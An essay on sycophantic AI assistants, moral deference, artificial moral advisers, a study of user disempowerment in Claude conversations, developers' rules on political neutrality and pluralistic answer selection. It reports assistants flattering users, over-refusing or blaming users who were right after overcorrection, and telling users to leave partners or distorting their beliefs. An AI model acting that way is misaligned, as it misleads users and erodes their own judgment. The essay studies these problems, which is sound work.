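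Warning people that a chatbot may be sycophantic seems to do little to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

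### How training on approval rewards agreement

Training an assistant on raters' approval can make it sycophantic even if they only slightly prefer affirming replies. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the reply that takes the user's side. Under the same assumptions as the 60/40 example, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained assistant would take the user's side about 88% of the time. Raters can have this preference without wanting flattery, since they may just find the agreeable reply a little kinder.

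The evidence fits this account. In their work on ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues examined human preference datasets that developers use for training and found that these rewarded sycophantic replies. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, describes sycophancy as a predictable by-product of rewards based on what users like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after acknowledging that it had made the model sycophantic.

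A thumbs-up from the user is probably a more dangerous signal than one from a paid rater, because a rater who reads a stranger's quarrel has less reason to enjoy the flattery than the person it flatters. A company that wants people to come back also has a reason not to correct the flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people more willing to return.

Training on user approval may still discourage the most blatant flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people replies to conflicts, written at five levels from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for replies between the extremes. This is compatible with the finding of Cheng and colleagues, because they compared affirmation only with disapproval. Training on approval might therefore produce an assistant that takes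 the user's side in measured language, which is harder to notice than gushing.

### Contrary and preachy assistants

A developer who trains against agreement can produce an assistant that argues with people who are right. Suppose the daughter has spent months on her decision and asks for help telling her brother. An assistant trained to push back might remind her again of his view and suggest she reflect on her motives. This also influences her, and she may lose confidence in a reasonable decision or stop asking for help. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic, and someone who has just left a violent partner may need to hear plainly that they did nothing wrong.

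A sycophancy test that covers only users who were in the wrong won't detect whether an assistant has started blaming more users who were in the right. For example, outsiders might blame the user in 500 of 1,000 disputes and clear the user in the other 500. Before retraining, the assistant clears 250 of the users whom outsiders blame and blames 25 of those whom outsiders clear. After retraining, it clears only 100 of the first group but blames 200 of the second. Its sycophancy rate, measured on the first group, falls from 50% to 20%, but the number of disputes in which it disagrees with outsiders rises from 275 to 300.

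Simple remedies for excessive agreement tend to make models disagree when they shouldn't. Kim and Flanigan told models to judge independently, which also made them resist helpful corrections. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, according to Stanford (2026), but a model that becomes more critical of everyone will also criticise people who deserve support. Anthropic's grader could miss this problem because it gives models credit for pushing back and for staying firm when challenged. An assistant that disagreed with every user might score well on both, so the halved rate for Opus 4.7 does not measure how often it now disputes a sound decision.

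## When users defer to an assistant's verdict

Users could let an assistant do their moral thinking even if it never flattered them. Suppose the daughter has no view of her own, asks whether to move her father into a care home, reads "Yes, you should", and books a room. She has adopted the assistant's view without grasping the reasons for it. Philosophers call this moral deference. They disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with it, and most of their examples involve friends rather than machines.

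People seldom object to deference about facts, such as taking a stranger's word that a train leaves at 9.14. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, contrasts taking someone's word that it is raining with taking their word that a war is unjust. The best-known example of moral deference comes from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has recently realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

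Sliwa (2012) adds a more disturbing case in *In defense of moral testimony*. Sam sees a child drowning in a lake, can't decide whether to ruin his expensive suit by saving the child, and phones a friend for advice.

### What might be wrong with Eleanor's belief

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses several explanations, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that trusting others on moral matters damages a person's character. Hills's own work emphasises moral understanding. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she takes this to be the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Eleanor could not tell a dinner guest why eating meat is wrong, or work out whether the same reasons apply to eggs or leather shoes. The traveller has no similar need to know why the train leaves at 9.14. Hills thinks adults have strong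 reasons to think through moral questions for themselves, though she allows that deferring is probably right in some situations.

Deference may also affect the worth of what Eleanor does. Kant held that people should act because of duty, not merely in accordance with it, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* mentions this as a possible objection to deference. If Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend said so, she may be doing the right thing for a reason that has nothing to do with animals.

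*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that Eleanor gains at best knowledge without understanding, but argues that this makes deference less than ideal but not bad. Ignoring her friend would not improve her understanding. She could also believe her friend now and look for the reasons later, or ask for them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential.

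Sarah McGrath treats the asymmetry as a puzzle for moral realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). People readily defer to experts about deep and unobvious facts in science. If there are such moral facts too, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to scientists. One possible answer is that nobody can identify moral experts by their track record. Anyone can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check her friend's moral verdicts, Eleanor would have to use her own moral judgment, which she was trying to avoid relying on.

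This problem applies mainly to pure deference, which McGrath distinguishes from impure deference in the interview *Are there moral experts?*. Eleanor's deference is impure if she trusts her friend because the friend knows more about how farms treat animals, and pure if both know the same facts. A record of factual accuracy can justify impure deference, but it doesn't show that the friend weighs those facts well.

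Enoch (2014) argues in *A defense of moral deference* that deference is sometimes required. His argument begins with a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, at least when all else is equal. Suppose Eleanor judges questions like this one correctly 70% of the time and her friend does so 90% of the time. If Eleanor relies on her own judgment, she accepts a 30% risk of error instead of 10%, and a mistake could harm other people or animals. Enoch still grants that there is something "fishy" about moral deference. His argument also requires Eleanor to know that her friend is more likely to be right, and it is not obvious how she could know this without a track record.

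Sliwa's examples suggest that people can have reason to trust an adviser's judgment because the adviser is impartial or experienced, even if they can't check whether the adviser's past verdicts were right. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his richer parents to pay more than hers. They know that a yes would save them money, so they ask a friend who has nothing to gain. Sliwa also compares judging fairness to reading X-rays, which people learn by seeing many of them, and suggests that someone who grew up with several siblings may be better at spotting unfairness. Sliwa argues that cases like Eleanor's and Sam's disturb us because they involve moral ignorance, controversy or an ulterior motive, not because someone relies on another person's word. Sam's friend gives him good advice, for example, but it disturbs us that he needed it, because a decent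 person wouldn't have.

These examples make it hard to defend a general rule against moral deference. However, Tom and Sara already believe in fairness and are asking only whether it applies, while Eleanor adopts a moral view she did not hold before. Sliwa doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between these two kinds of deference. Fileva thinks that a moderate case against moral deference succeeds but that the major explanations of what is wrong with deferring, including Hills's appeal to understanding, all fail.

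### When the adviser is an assistant

An assistant has some advantages over Eleanor's friend. It can explain a verdict at any length and answer follow-up questions at any hour, so a user who wants to understand the verdict probably can. The user can assess the assistant's reasons even if those reasons played no part in producing the verdict. But a user who takes the verdict on trust needs the process that produced it to be reliable, and a plausible explanation written afterwards is no evidence that it was.

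Much deference to an assistant is also impure, meaning that it rests partly on the assistant's knowledge of the facts. The assistant may know far more than the daughter about how dementia progresses, and she would be sensible to rely on that knowledge. But a bare "Yes, you should" combines that knowledge with a judgment about how much her job matters. She could ask which facts the verdict depends on, accept those, and weigh the considerations herself.

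The track-record problem is worse with an assistant than with a friend. Someone who has known a friend for twenty years has seen how they treat waiters and whether they apologise. A user sees only an assistant's words, and its developer may replace the model next month. Success at tax questions and computer code doesn't show that an assistant has good judgement about what someone should do. Sliwa's reasons for trusting an adviser are also less secure when the adviser is an assistant. It has no stake in a wedding, but training on approval may have biased it towards whoever is asking.

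People may trust an assistant's verdict anyway. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu) cites research in which Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. These ratings can't show that the model is a moral expert, because the readers had to use their own judgment to rate the advice.

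A user may also mistake confidence for expertise. In April 2025, Hubbard and colleagues ran four models 15 times each on choices between competing values. In one choice, a chief executive can afford either safer working conditions or less pollution, but not both. The models rated such choices as difficult, yet they chose with greater certainty than people had in earlier research. The test was small and developers have since replaced the models, but the results suggest a risk for users who take a firm answer as a sign that the question is settled.

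Not knowing an assistant's values matters more when users defer to it on moral questions than when they defer to it about trains. A Catholic who asks a priest about divorce knows roughly which commitments shape the answer and can allow for them. Hubbard and colleagues cite research that finds AI models biased towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They warn that users may unknowingly be guided by principles they do not share, and that a company could direct its assistant towards goals such as increased usage.

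Enoch's argument from risk also works differently when many people defer to the same adviser. Suppose a million people face the same moral question, and each has an independent 80% chance of judging it correctly. About 200,000 will be wrong. If they all defer to an assistant with a 90% chance of being right, the expected number of mistakes falls to 100,000, so each person has a reason to defer. But there is now a 10% chance that all million will be wrong, with nobody left who disagrees and might persuade the rest. The duty to minimise one's own risk of wrongdoing does not cover this shared risk.

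### Advisers built for the purpose

Philosophers have proposed artificial moral advisers, AI systems designed to help people make moral decisions. Some would only give verdicts. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, object that this would deprive people of chances to develop their own moral reasoning, and they review two alternatives that leave more to the user.

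In 2018, Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an adviser that applies moral principles chosen by the user. The daughter might tell it that her father's earlier wishes matter most, and it would gather the evidence on home care and recommend the option that best fits. She would defer to it only on which option serves her values, and she can check that more easily than a verdict about what her values should be. But she has to know her values and how to rank them before she asks. Giubilini and colleagues now also criticise the proposal because it relies on fixed inputs, so its guidance may no longer suit users whose values change.

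Lara and Deckers (2020) proposed an adviser that avoids verdicts about what to do. Like Socrates, it would question users about their values and assess how well their replies stood up to evidence, logic and ethical scrutiny. Giubilini and colleagues think this emphasis on argument could leave too little room for emotion in moral reasoning. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that such an adviser could be neutral, since something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. For example, if it asked the daughter five questions about her father's wishes and one about her job, she could probably guess which answer it favoured.

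Giubilini and colleagues propose iSAGE, a language model trained further on material about one person, such as their reflections on ethics, social media posts and past decisions. It would tell users what their choices suggest they value and would probably do now, along with its reasons and its confidence. In their example, Alex cares about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. The system detects from her calendar that she is visiting home less often, tells her so, and suggests video calls. It could also show her that her career has become more important to her relative to her family over the past year, and let her decide whether she wants that.

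The proposal was hypothetical and untested when it was written. It also faces an objection, which Lang takes from the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, that a personalised model tries to predict something the person has to decide. Even if Alex had a perfect forecast that she will choose her career, she would not know from it whether she ought to.

### People who are trying to change

Lang prefers personalised advisers to those with a built-in moral theory, but thinks they face what he calls the Anchoring Problem. His adviser would keep one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and its advice would aim to narrow the gap between the two. Suppose the user is a lapsed vegetarian who wants to be a strict one. A generous host offers them a meat dish, and they ask the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser refers to the vegetarian ideal, and the user replies that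 this isn't who they are.

Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser's model may have been wrong from the start, the user's values may have changed, or the user may still hold the old values and be making excuses because the food smells good. If the user says "I never believed that," the adviser's model was probably wrong, and if the user says "I no longer believe that," their values have probably changed. But a user making excuses could say either, and may be sincere. An adviser can therefore err by holding people to values they have outgrown ("dropping anchor") or by accepting every excuse ("chasing the horizon").

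He proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser would ask what had changed, what the user was feeling, and whether they had met demands like this before. An abrupt change with little explanation would need more support than a small one with an obvious cause. The adviser could not veto the user's decision, but it would not update its model of their values until they had made a case.

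This gives articulate users an advantage, because people can't always explain a real change in their values. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. By default, Lang's adviser would support the values a person has considered and endorsed, and by Huck's values, he should have turned Jim in. Lang says this support should be open to challenge in such cases, but Huck could not have made the argument. An adviser with a fixed rule against slavery would have served him better.

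Lang also worries that users will believe what the adviser says about them because it seems to know them so well. He cites research on automation bias, people's tendency to give machines more authority than they deserve. If the adviser wrongly tells Alex that she values success above loyalty, she may start to live that way and so make the claim true. She would be deferring to the adviser about who she is, even though it never told her what was right.

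### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

People already use general-purpose assistants in the way these philosophers discuss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentic to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values.

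They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. The table gives their example of each kind of disempowerment, with the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind | What happens in the forest example | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | An assistant leads the person to believe that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
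| Value judgment distortion | The person believes the forest matters, but pressure they don't notice leads them to put economic needs first | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The person values the forest but has an assistant write a public comment that misstates their position | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. For value judgments, a conversation was moderate if the user regularly relied on Claude for verdicts such as whether they were a good person. It was severe if the user systematically left moral judgment to Claude, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

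One in 2,100 conversations in the sample, or about 700, had severe potential for value judgment distortion. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such conversations daily. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential for this distortion, at about 8%.

In the conversations that raised concerns about value judgments, users nearly always asked Claude for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed it. Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told some users to leave them. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude going along with it, and concludes that reducing sycophancy will not be enough.

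### Potential and harm

The figure of 1 in 2,100 measures how often there is a risk of harm, not how often harm occurs. Sharma and colleagues compare the risk to that of visiting a doctor, who controls a patient's access to treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. This control creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor does not disempower patients. Sharma and colleagues also say that deference is not a problem in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to defer.

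The researchers looked separately for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, and then written things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in this sample where a user's value judgments had become distorted. They rightly caution that this does not prove it never happened, because they could detect it only if the user recognised the change and said so in the same conversation. The study therefore gives no estimate of how often Claude distorts people's values.

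In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where users showed signs of actual value or action distortion, partly because regret counted as one of those signs. It remained above average where users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them.

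Users may have approved because they wanted a clear answer and got a useful one, so high approval does not show that they enjoyed losing their independence. Users who rate replies may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the raters would have rated a more cautious reply to the same message.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to elicit such replies, had Claude produce 32 responses to each, and used a standard preference model to pick the best. Picking from more responses barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. Users had appeared to favor these replies, but the preference model neither favored nor penalized them much.

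The grading in this test depended on a view about good advice. If a user asked Claude for a value judgment, a direct answer could count as disempowering, but refusing or referring the user back to their own values would not. Sharma and colleagues found that the grader sometimes graded the same advice differently because one version added something like "but you know best". If the daughter has thought for months and wants a second opinion, those words will do little to protect her judgment.

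### Whether a value judgment can be authentic

A researcher needs some idea of a person's own values to call one of their value judgments inauthentic. By values, Sharma and colleagues mean deep principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences, and they think each person must discover these for themselves. They admit that conversations seldom reveal these values, so they measured the potential for inauthentic judgments.

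Giubilini and colleagues question whether people always have values to discover before they choose, since experience, other people's reactions and the choices themselves help to form those values. They cite Sartre's view that people create who they are by choosing, and Aristotle's that people become just by doing just things. In their example, an environmentalist with family far away has to decide whether to fly home. The person sincerely cares about both the environment and family, and may find out which matters more only by deciding. If an assistant recommended the flight, nobody could check that advice against a ranking of the two commitments that the person had not yet formed.

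They still think a fairly stable self guides people's choices in the short and medium term, though it changes over longer periods. So in some cases it is reasonable to suspect that something has gone wrong, such as when someone who has campaigned to protect forests for ten years supports clearing one after twenty minutes with an assistant.

Many cases are less clear. In Anthropic's example of value judgment distortion, a person deciding whether to leave a job begins to weigh titles or pay more heavily than values they actually hold, such as creative fulfilment. But someone with a new baby might have good reason to care more about pay than they used to. The shift in priorities would look the same whether the assistant had displaced their values or helped them notice that their life had changed. Similarly, if Eleanor already cared about animal suffering but had never connected it with her dinner,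 her friend's verdict might fit her values better than her old habits did.

An authentic judgment can still be wrong. If a user sincerely believes that a wife should obey her husband and condemns his wife for taking a job, his judgment is authentic, but an assistant that changed his mind might do some good. Sharma and colleagues' framework does not cover whether such a change would be an improvement.

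The forest example is convincing mainly because the person does not notice the pressure, and hidden pressure is objectionable whether or not anyone has a true self. A more modest test is whether people would keep a judgment after seeing how the assistant led them to it and hearing the best reasons against it. Someone who came to value the forest less through fair argument could pass, while someone the assistant had worn down might not. Researchers can't tell which happened from a single transcript. They would have to talk to the users and follow them over time, as Sharma and colleagues recommend.

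## Ways an assistant can answer

The kind of reply the daughter gets affects whether she keeps her own judgment. An assistant could reply to her, or to a voter who asks "Should military service be mandatory?", in at least five ways, which these invented examples illustrate.

| Policy | Care home | Military service |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "That's a decision for you and your family." | "I don't take positions on political questions." |
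| Set out the main views | Reasons to move him and reasons to keep him at home | The best arguments of supporters and opponents |
| Answer from the user's values | "You said his wishes come first, so keep him at home while he still knows the house." | "You think the state may compel people only in an emergency, so you should oppose it in peacetime." |
| Give a reasoned opinion | "I'd move him, because you can't keep him safe at night and keep your job." | "I'd oppose it, because volunteers could fill the gap." |
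| Report what a population thinks | "Most people who have cared for a parent with dementia would move him." | "Most people in your country support it, mainly for defence." |

An assistant can combine these policies, for example by setting out the main views and adding an opinion if the user asks for one.

### Declining or setting out the main views

An assistant that declines to answer doesn't argue for either side, and it keeps its developer out of disputes about conscription. But people who needed help go without it. A voter can read a newspaper instead, and the law will stay as it is for now whatever he concludes. The daughter may have to tell the care home by Friday whether she wants the room. If she can't decide, her father stays where he is, so a refusal favours one of her two options. The assistant could still help her by explaining the fees, the contract and the likely course of the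 illness, and withholding only its verdict.

Setting out the main views protects users from a one-sided selection of facts, and it helps most when they have heard only one side. It does little for a daughter who has read both sides of the care home question for months and still can't decide. Her family's decision also has no organised groups on each side whose arguments the assistant could report. The assistant has to construct the two positions itself, and her brother might not recognise the one attributed to him.

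*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a comment on the 2024 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, says that institutions often give vague "both sides" answers to avoid looking biased. It calls such answers inadequate when the stakes are high, and proposes that an assistant separate empirical claims from value judgments and point out where values conflict. The voter could then see that research might settle how many soldiers a draft would provide, but not whether a state may compel the young to serve.

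### Answering from the user's values

An assistant can recommend the option that best serves what the daughter says matters to her, like the adviser Giubilini and Savulescu proposed. This leaves the value judgments to her, if she is ready to make them, but her father's interests count only as far as she cares about them.

An assistant answering questions about conscription may simply repeat voters' own opinions back to them. If it gives voters who put freedom first an argument against the draft and those who put duty first an argument for it, neither group learns why anyone disagrees. Values also don't automatically lead to a particular policy. Someone who cares most about freedom might support conscription if they expect an invasion, since an occupying army could leave them less free than a year of military service would. An assistant that ignores the chance of invasion is inferring the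 voter's position from a stereotype of people who value freedom.

### Giving an opinion openly

When a daughter asks about a care home for her father and writes "Just tell me what you would do", only an opinion answers her question. She can reject that opinion if the assistant gives its reasons. An assistant may also move many users to the same conclusion. That risk matters more for a question like conscription, because a slight lean repeated across an electorate could help change a law that binds everyone. An opinion about the care home affects one family, but the father has the most at stake and didn't ask for it.

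Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) drafts rules for an assistant that has views and is open about them. It gives ideal replies to imagined requests for advice and compares them with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These assistants often produced a detailed analysis before they had enough context, and seldom questioned whether the user was making the decision in a sensible way.

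The draft describes the assistant as an adviser and not a decision-maker. The assistant should ask questions when it needs to, but give a recommendation if the user wants one and has supplied enough context. It should not push users towards a conclusion, though it can raise something they have missed as long as it doesn't disguise its reason for doing so.

In one of the note's scenarios, a legislative aide asks which health bills a senator should prioritise. She wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. Ideally, the assistant recommends bills that meet those criteria, then says "One thing I'll flag separately" and mentions a pandemic preparedness bill, admitting that it isn't a political winner but explaining that it could matter enormously in another pandemic. Similarly, if the daughter asks which of two care homes is better, an assistant could compare them and add separately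 that she hasn't mentioned what her father wants. She can see that this goes beyond her question and ignore it if she likes, which she couldn't do if the assistant had quietly adjusted the comparison to discourage the move.

Forethought wants assistants to disagree more readily when the stakes are high and the disagreement rests on uncontroversial principles, such as the common good. An assistant should state its disagreement, give a reason and move on, still helping unless the request is harmful. In another scenario, an executive dismisses safety research as "sci-fi nonsense" and asks how to justify giving it little computing power. Ideally, the assistant says that many experts take the risks seriously, then offers an honest way to explain the decision.

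Under the draft, the assistant should also hold back a remark if the user might find it preachy or irrelevant, which could bring sycophancy back. A brother who is certain that his sister is selfish may most need to hear about her lost sleep, even though he will be the least receptive to it. Someone also has to decide which considerations to raise, and a voter who thinks governments did too much during COVID would not have picked the pandemic bill. The author spent only a couple of days on the note, calls its conclusions very tentative, and reports no test of whether people decide better with such replies.

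### The developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to avoid taking sides on contested political questions by default. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, says that the assistant should not steer users with an agenda and should default to objectivity. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists that version's rules, including "Assume an objective point of view", "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and "Don't be sycophantic".

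The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists selective emphasis and refusal to engage with controversial topics among the possible forms of steering. By that standard, declining to discuss conscription is not necessarily neutral. Users and developers can override the document's defaults, so a student preparing for a debate could ask for only the case in favour of conscription. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company does not train its models to decide which instructions to follow based on their own view of what is good for society. Forethought's draft is compatible with this approach when the assistant raises a concern and then does what the user asked.

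The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* compares Claude to a person who has good values and is extremely good at their job. On political questions, Claude is meant to give balanced information and, by default, keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself, as many professionals do with the public. Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained Claude on traits written in the first person. These include avoiding "strong partisan stances" on complex issues where Claude believes reasonable people can disagree, and not using rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

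Applying either trait requires further judgment. Someone who regards conscription as a form of slavery may deny that reasonable people can support it, and Claude has to decide whether that person is right. "Unduly" implies that some influence on political views is acceptable but doesn't specify how much. The traits concern only politics, so Claude could follow them fully and still tell the daughter that her brother is selfish. The constitution's broader request that Claude respect people's right to reach their own conclusions does cover her case.

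### Why strict neutrality may be impossible

The conscription question shows why political neutrality may be impossible for an assistant, as Fisher and colleagues (2025) claim in their position paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It*. An assistant has to call the policy something, and "national service" and "forced military labour" each favour one side. It also has to decide how much space to give each view. If 80% of a country supports conscription, equal space may make the opposition look larger than it is, but space in proportion to support makes it harder for a minority to persuade anyone.

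Some views will be left out entirely. Few answers would mention the anarchist view that a country should have no army, because most people don't take it seriously. Leaving it out may be sensible, but it requires a judgment about which political views are worth including.

These problems don't make every answer equally biased. A tester could show an answer to committed supporters and opponents of conscription, and ask each group whether it states their case as well as they would have. An answer that satisfies both groups is fairer between them than one that satisfies only the supporters, even if anarchists are still unhappy with it.

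### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect more than one view.

- Overton pluralism means that a single response covers the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
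- Steerable pluralism means that the model can answer from a particular perspective when someone specifies it.
- Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

Suppose 60% of a country supports conscription and 40% opposes it. A model with Overton pluralism explains both positions to every voter. A steerable model can answer as a pacifist would if a voter asks it to. A model with distributional pluralism supports conscription in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%. That would suit a researcher who wants to estimate public opinion, but each voter would get only one position, chosen at random.

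In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) asked the audience how many valid jokes a model could tell in reply to "Tell me a joke". Jokes are an easy case because nobody is worse off for hearing a different joke than their neighbour hears. Users have more reason to care which acceptable answer they get when they ask for advice.

Each kind of pluralism requires the developer to make a value judgment. For Overton pluralism, the developer must decide which answers are reasonable; for steerable pluralism, which perspectives the model may adopt; and for distributional pluralism, whose answers the model should match.

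Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that better coverage of views is not enough, and that the main failure of current assistants is sycophancy. An assistant might describe five views of conscription to a voter who asks a neutral question, but still agree with the next voter, who says that only cowards oppose it.

### Simulation-augmented generation

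Milli and colleagues propose a way to report a population's views without running a survey for every question. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, they call it simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE, and describe models that use it as "faithful mirrors of society". For the conscription question, it would work as follows:

1. The model chooses a suitable reference population, such as the people of the user's country. The user may be able to change this choice.
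2. The model selects a small number of individuals from that population to simulate.
3. It asks each simulated person an open-ended question, such as which considerations matter most to them.
4. It synthesizes their answers into one response that reflects the range of views.
5. It discloses who it consulted and how representative the response is.

A simulated person in this method is a language model that is given information about one individual and predicts what that individual would say. In one experiment by Kraiczy and colleagues, the information included a participant's age, sex, religion, politics, education and income, along with the participant's written opinions and votes on other people's opinions. The real person doesn't answer the new question or see the answer given on their behalf.

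Ordinary assistants also reflect somebody's views, but as Kraiczy and colleagues point out, users often can't tell whose. With SAGE, the daughter could learn that the response drew on ten simulated people in their fifties and sixties who had cared for a parent. If none of them had a job to lose, she could take that into account when weighing the response.

### Ten slots for a hundred people

A model can't question thousands of simulated people while a user waits. It might question only ten of 1,000 available, so the result depends heavily on which ten it selects. Kraiczy and colleagues want the selection to be proportional. Suppose a population has 100 people and the response has ten slots, each for one person's answer. Any group of ten then has a claim to one slot, and any group of 30 to three, but the strength of a group's claim depends on how much its members agree.

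In general, a group $S$ has a claim to $\ell$ of the $k$ slots if it contains at least $\ell n/k$ of the $n$ people. Let $r_i(o)$ be how highly person $i$ rates response $o$. The selection is proportional if, for every such group and every response $c$ that it leaves out, at least $\ell$ of the selected responses $o$ satisfy

$$\max_{i\in S} r_i(o) \;\ge\; \min_{i\in S} r_i(c)$$

The right-hand side is the lowest rating that anyone in the group gives the omitted response. The selection must contain $\ell$ responses that some member rates at least that highly. This requirement is demanding if everyone in the group loves the omitted response, but weak if they disagree about it. Even for a united group, the guarantee is modest, because each of these responses has to satisfy only one member.

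The selection algorithm gives each of the 100 people one token, and each slot requires ten tokens. At first, the algorithm counts people as supporting a response only if they rate it extremely highly, then it gradually lowers this standard. As soon as a response's supporters together hold ten tokens, the response gets a slot and they spend ten tokens on it.

Suppose 62 people support conscription for the sake of defence, 30 oppose it because conscripts lose years of work, and eight are pacifists. Each group rates its own members' responses highly and all others poorly. The 62 buy six slots and have two tokens left, while the 30 buy exactly three. The pacifists have too few tokens to buy one. The algorithm has to lower its standard until the pacifists and the two supporters with tokens left all accept the same response. That response takes the last slot, although the pacifists may barely tolerate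 it.

Small groups can therefore be left out. In one example from the paper, about 80% of the simulated people agreed that pension fund managers should be free to weigh ethical or political factors, even if returns fell slightly. With four slots, a group needed 25% of the population to be guaranteed one, so those who disagreed had no guarantee of being represented. A user who read four favourable answers might conclude that hardly anyone objected. With ten slots, a group of 10% would be large enough, but Kraiczy and colleagues leave the number of slots to whoever builds the system.

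They compare their algorithm with k-means, a standard method that sorts responses into clusters and can then pick the one nearest the centre of each. In their example, six people compete for three slots; four share one view, and the other two each hold a different one. K-means selects one response for each of the three views. This fails the proportional standard, which entitles four people out of six to two slots. But a voter who wants to know the arguments learns more from three different views than from two responses that share a view and one that differs. When slots are scarce, representing people in proportion can conflict with Overton pluralism, which aims to cover the reasonable views.

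### How many people to simulate

A system built this way would need data on far fewer people than live in the country. If the population has $N$ people, Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample of

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2kN}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

people is enough for an approximate guarantee. Here $\varepsilon$ is the extra share of the population that a group needs before its claim counts, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. For the world's 8 billion people, with ten slots, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 16,000. The paper says roughly 9,000, which would be correct for $\varepsilon = 0.04$. At 0.03, a group would need 13% of the world's population instead of 10% to have a claim to one slot.

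Population size makes little difference. For a country of 80 million, the formula gives a sample size of about 13,400. The result assumes that the system has each sampled person's ideal response, so it accounts for sampling error but not for errors in simulating people.

Questioning all 16,000 simulated people for every prompt would still be too slow, so the researchers train a faster model to predict where each person's answer would fall on a map of opinions. People tend to agree with responses close to their own on this map. The algorithm uses the predicted positions to choose a few people, and the system questions only them.

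Errors in the simulations and in these predictions weaken the guarantee. On the map, each person's rating of a response is the cosine of the angle between their positions, so a perfect match scores 1. Let $\alpha$ be the largest angle by which a simulation misses the real person's view, and $\eta$ the largest error in predicting where a simulated answer will fall. If everyone in a group rates an omitted response at $\cos\beta$ or higher, the method guarantees only responses that some member rates at

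$$\cos(\beta + 2\alpha + 4\eta)$$

or higher. Suppose $\beta$ is 20°, $\alpha$ is 10° and $\eta$ is 5°. The group's members all rate the omitted response at 0.94 or higher, but the guarantee covers only responses that one of them rates at 0.5. This is a worst case, and the selection could be much better in practice.

### The tests on Remesh and Reddit

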